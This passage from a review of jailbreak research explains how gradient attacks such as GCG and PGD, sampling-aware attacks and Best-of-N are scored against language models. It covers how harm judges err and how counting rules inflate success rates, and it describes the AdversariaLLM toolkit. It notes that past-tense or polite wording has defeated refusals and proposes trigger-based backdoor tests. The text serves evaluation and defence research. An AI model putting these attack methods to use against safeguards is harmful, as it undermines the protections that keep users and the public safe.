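Here P(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x, and h(y) is the judge's score, from 0 to 1. If h(y) is an accurate probability that y is harmful, the sum is the probability of a harmful reply. Suppose one prompt makes the compliant opening 60% likely but leads to harmful replies only 5% of the time, while another makes the opening 10% likely and leads to harmful replies 40% of the time. The first prompt scores higher on the usual objective, but the second scores higher on the new one.

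The new objective raised the success rates of GCG and PGD on all five models without circuit breakers. On Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, it raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23%. The paper's abstract gives this increase as 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which the researchers had already broken the original Llama 3, and for those they started the search from the harmful replies they had obtained. The two figures are not comparable because the 2% is for all 200 requests.

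Much of the improvement came from choosing better among candidate prompts. On Llama 3, the researchers replaced GCG's gradient-guided proposals with random ones and used the new objective to select among them. This version beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. A low success rate for GCG may therefore be due as much to how it scores candidates as to how it generates them.

The new objective also makes the result depend more on the judge. The HarmBench classifier both guided GCG's search and graded the final replies, so the search could have exploited the classifier's mistakes, although Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples. PGD also improved when a different judge guided its search, so reusing the same judge cannot explain the whole effect.

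### Judges, samples and counting rules

The same attack can have very different success rates depending on how researchers count. Suppose each reply under attack has a 4% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. One judge makes no mistakes. A second recognises every harmful reply but also flags 5% of harmless ones, so it flags 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.8% of all replies. The last column applies the second judge to a model that never gives a harmful reply:

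| What counts as a success | Replies per request | Perfect judge | Judge with false alarms | Same judge, harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last attempt, one reply | 1 | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Last attempt, any of ten replies | 10 | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Any of 20 attempts, one reply each | 20 | 56% | 84% | 64% |
| Any of three attacks, 20 attempts each | 60 | 91% | 99.6% | 95% |

The faulty judge gives both models low scores under the strictest rule and scores close to 100% under the most generous one, although one model is harmless. Actual rates would grow differently, because real replies to similar prompts are not independent and later attempts usually work better than early ones. But false alarms would still accumulate as the number of replies grows.

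Extra samples also reveal real failures. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that many users sample replies from a deployed model, so rare harmful replies matter. Most attack studies use greedy generation, in which the model always picks the most likely token, and check only one reply at the end. Generating that reply takes less than 0.01% of the computation in GCG's default setup.

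The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, including one with circuit breakers, and divided a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and sampling replies. Sampling more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. In the best case, it matched the usual method's success rate with a hundredth of the computation. Many common ways of optimising the prompt had little effect on how harmful the replies were. Taking sampling into account could also change which model looked safest.

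Some of these gains may reflect judging errors, since the study relied on one judge, StrongREJECT. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and found many of them harmless. The replies came from four open models under direct requests and four attacks, including GCG with the REINFORCE objective. These errors were a particularly serious problem for Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and so gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

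Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at separating the harmful replies from the harmless ones. Agreement was around 90% in Mu's comparison, but the two studies used different samples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only replies that one judge had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. Its result therefore applies to difficult cases and does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies.

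The paper suggests multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. An attack with a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 0.5 would have a corrected rate of 40%. The correction is rough because it ignores harmful replies the judge missed. Precision also has to be measured separately for each attack and model.

Judges can also be biased towards particular models, so changing the judge could change how models rank. In their critique of safety evaluations, Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5.27 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

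They also reanalysed a published comparison of two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). By human judgement, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

The wording of a response can bias the model that judges its safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic phrasing alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges were not consistently more reliable. Combining several judges helped but did not remove the bias. The bias is a particular concern when evaluating defences that train a model to give a stock apology.

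### Proposals for better tests

Small samples add further uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. With 40 requests, the number Xhonneux and colleagues used, 20 successes give an interval of about 34% to 66%. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Results also depend on settings that papers often don't report. In six versions of the same GCG test on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate ranged from 47% to 85%. The lowest rate came from omitting the system prompt, but the rates still ranged from 71% to 85% among versions that included it.

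Beyer and colleagues recommend using larger datasets, equal computing budgets and more than one judge, and checking about 100 replies by hand. They also recommend reporting refusals of harmless requests alongside attack success. They acknowledge that larger tests could make this research too difficult for groups with little computing power, and that small samples are enough when an effect is large. For example, researchers don't need thousands of requests to detect that a new attack has raised success from a few percent to 100%.

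Schwinn and colleagues propose measuring how well an attack works separately from deciding what counts as harm. Researchers could train a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, then see which attacks recover the key. This test has a known solution and needs no judge. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest comparing attacks by how much each increases the probability of a compliant reply, but Geisler and colleagues' results show that this can be a poor guide to harm. Simple tests can show whether an optimiser works, but they can miss weaknesses that matter in practice. Schwinn and colleagues note that people, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a request in the past tense or wording it politely could defeat refusals.

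The toolkit *AdversariaLLM* puts several of these recommendations into practice. It includes 12 attacks, among them PGD on embeddings and Geisler and colleagues' PGD on relaxed tokens, and a companion package provides 13 judges. Of the five toolkits its developers compared, it was the only one with embedding attacks. It saves the tokens or embeddings from every step of an attack and can sample several replies at each step. It also records the computation used for search and for sampling separately, so researchers can compare GCG with an attack such as Best-of-N, which uses almost all of its computation for sampling.

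The toolkit also fixes errors that change the model's replies. Software often runs several prompts of different lengths together to save time, which can alter the output. With the standard code, the first 256 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's replies matched those produced by running each prompt alone in only 19% of cases. With the toolkit's code, they matched in 71%. The toolkit makes tests easier to repeat, but the judges it includes still make mistakes. The November 2025 version could directly test only defences built into the model, not external ones such as SmoothLLM.
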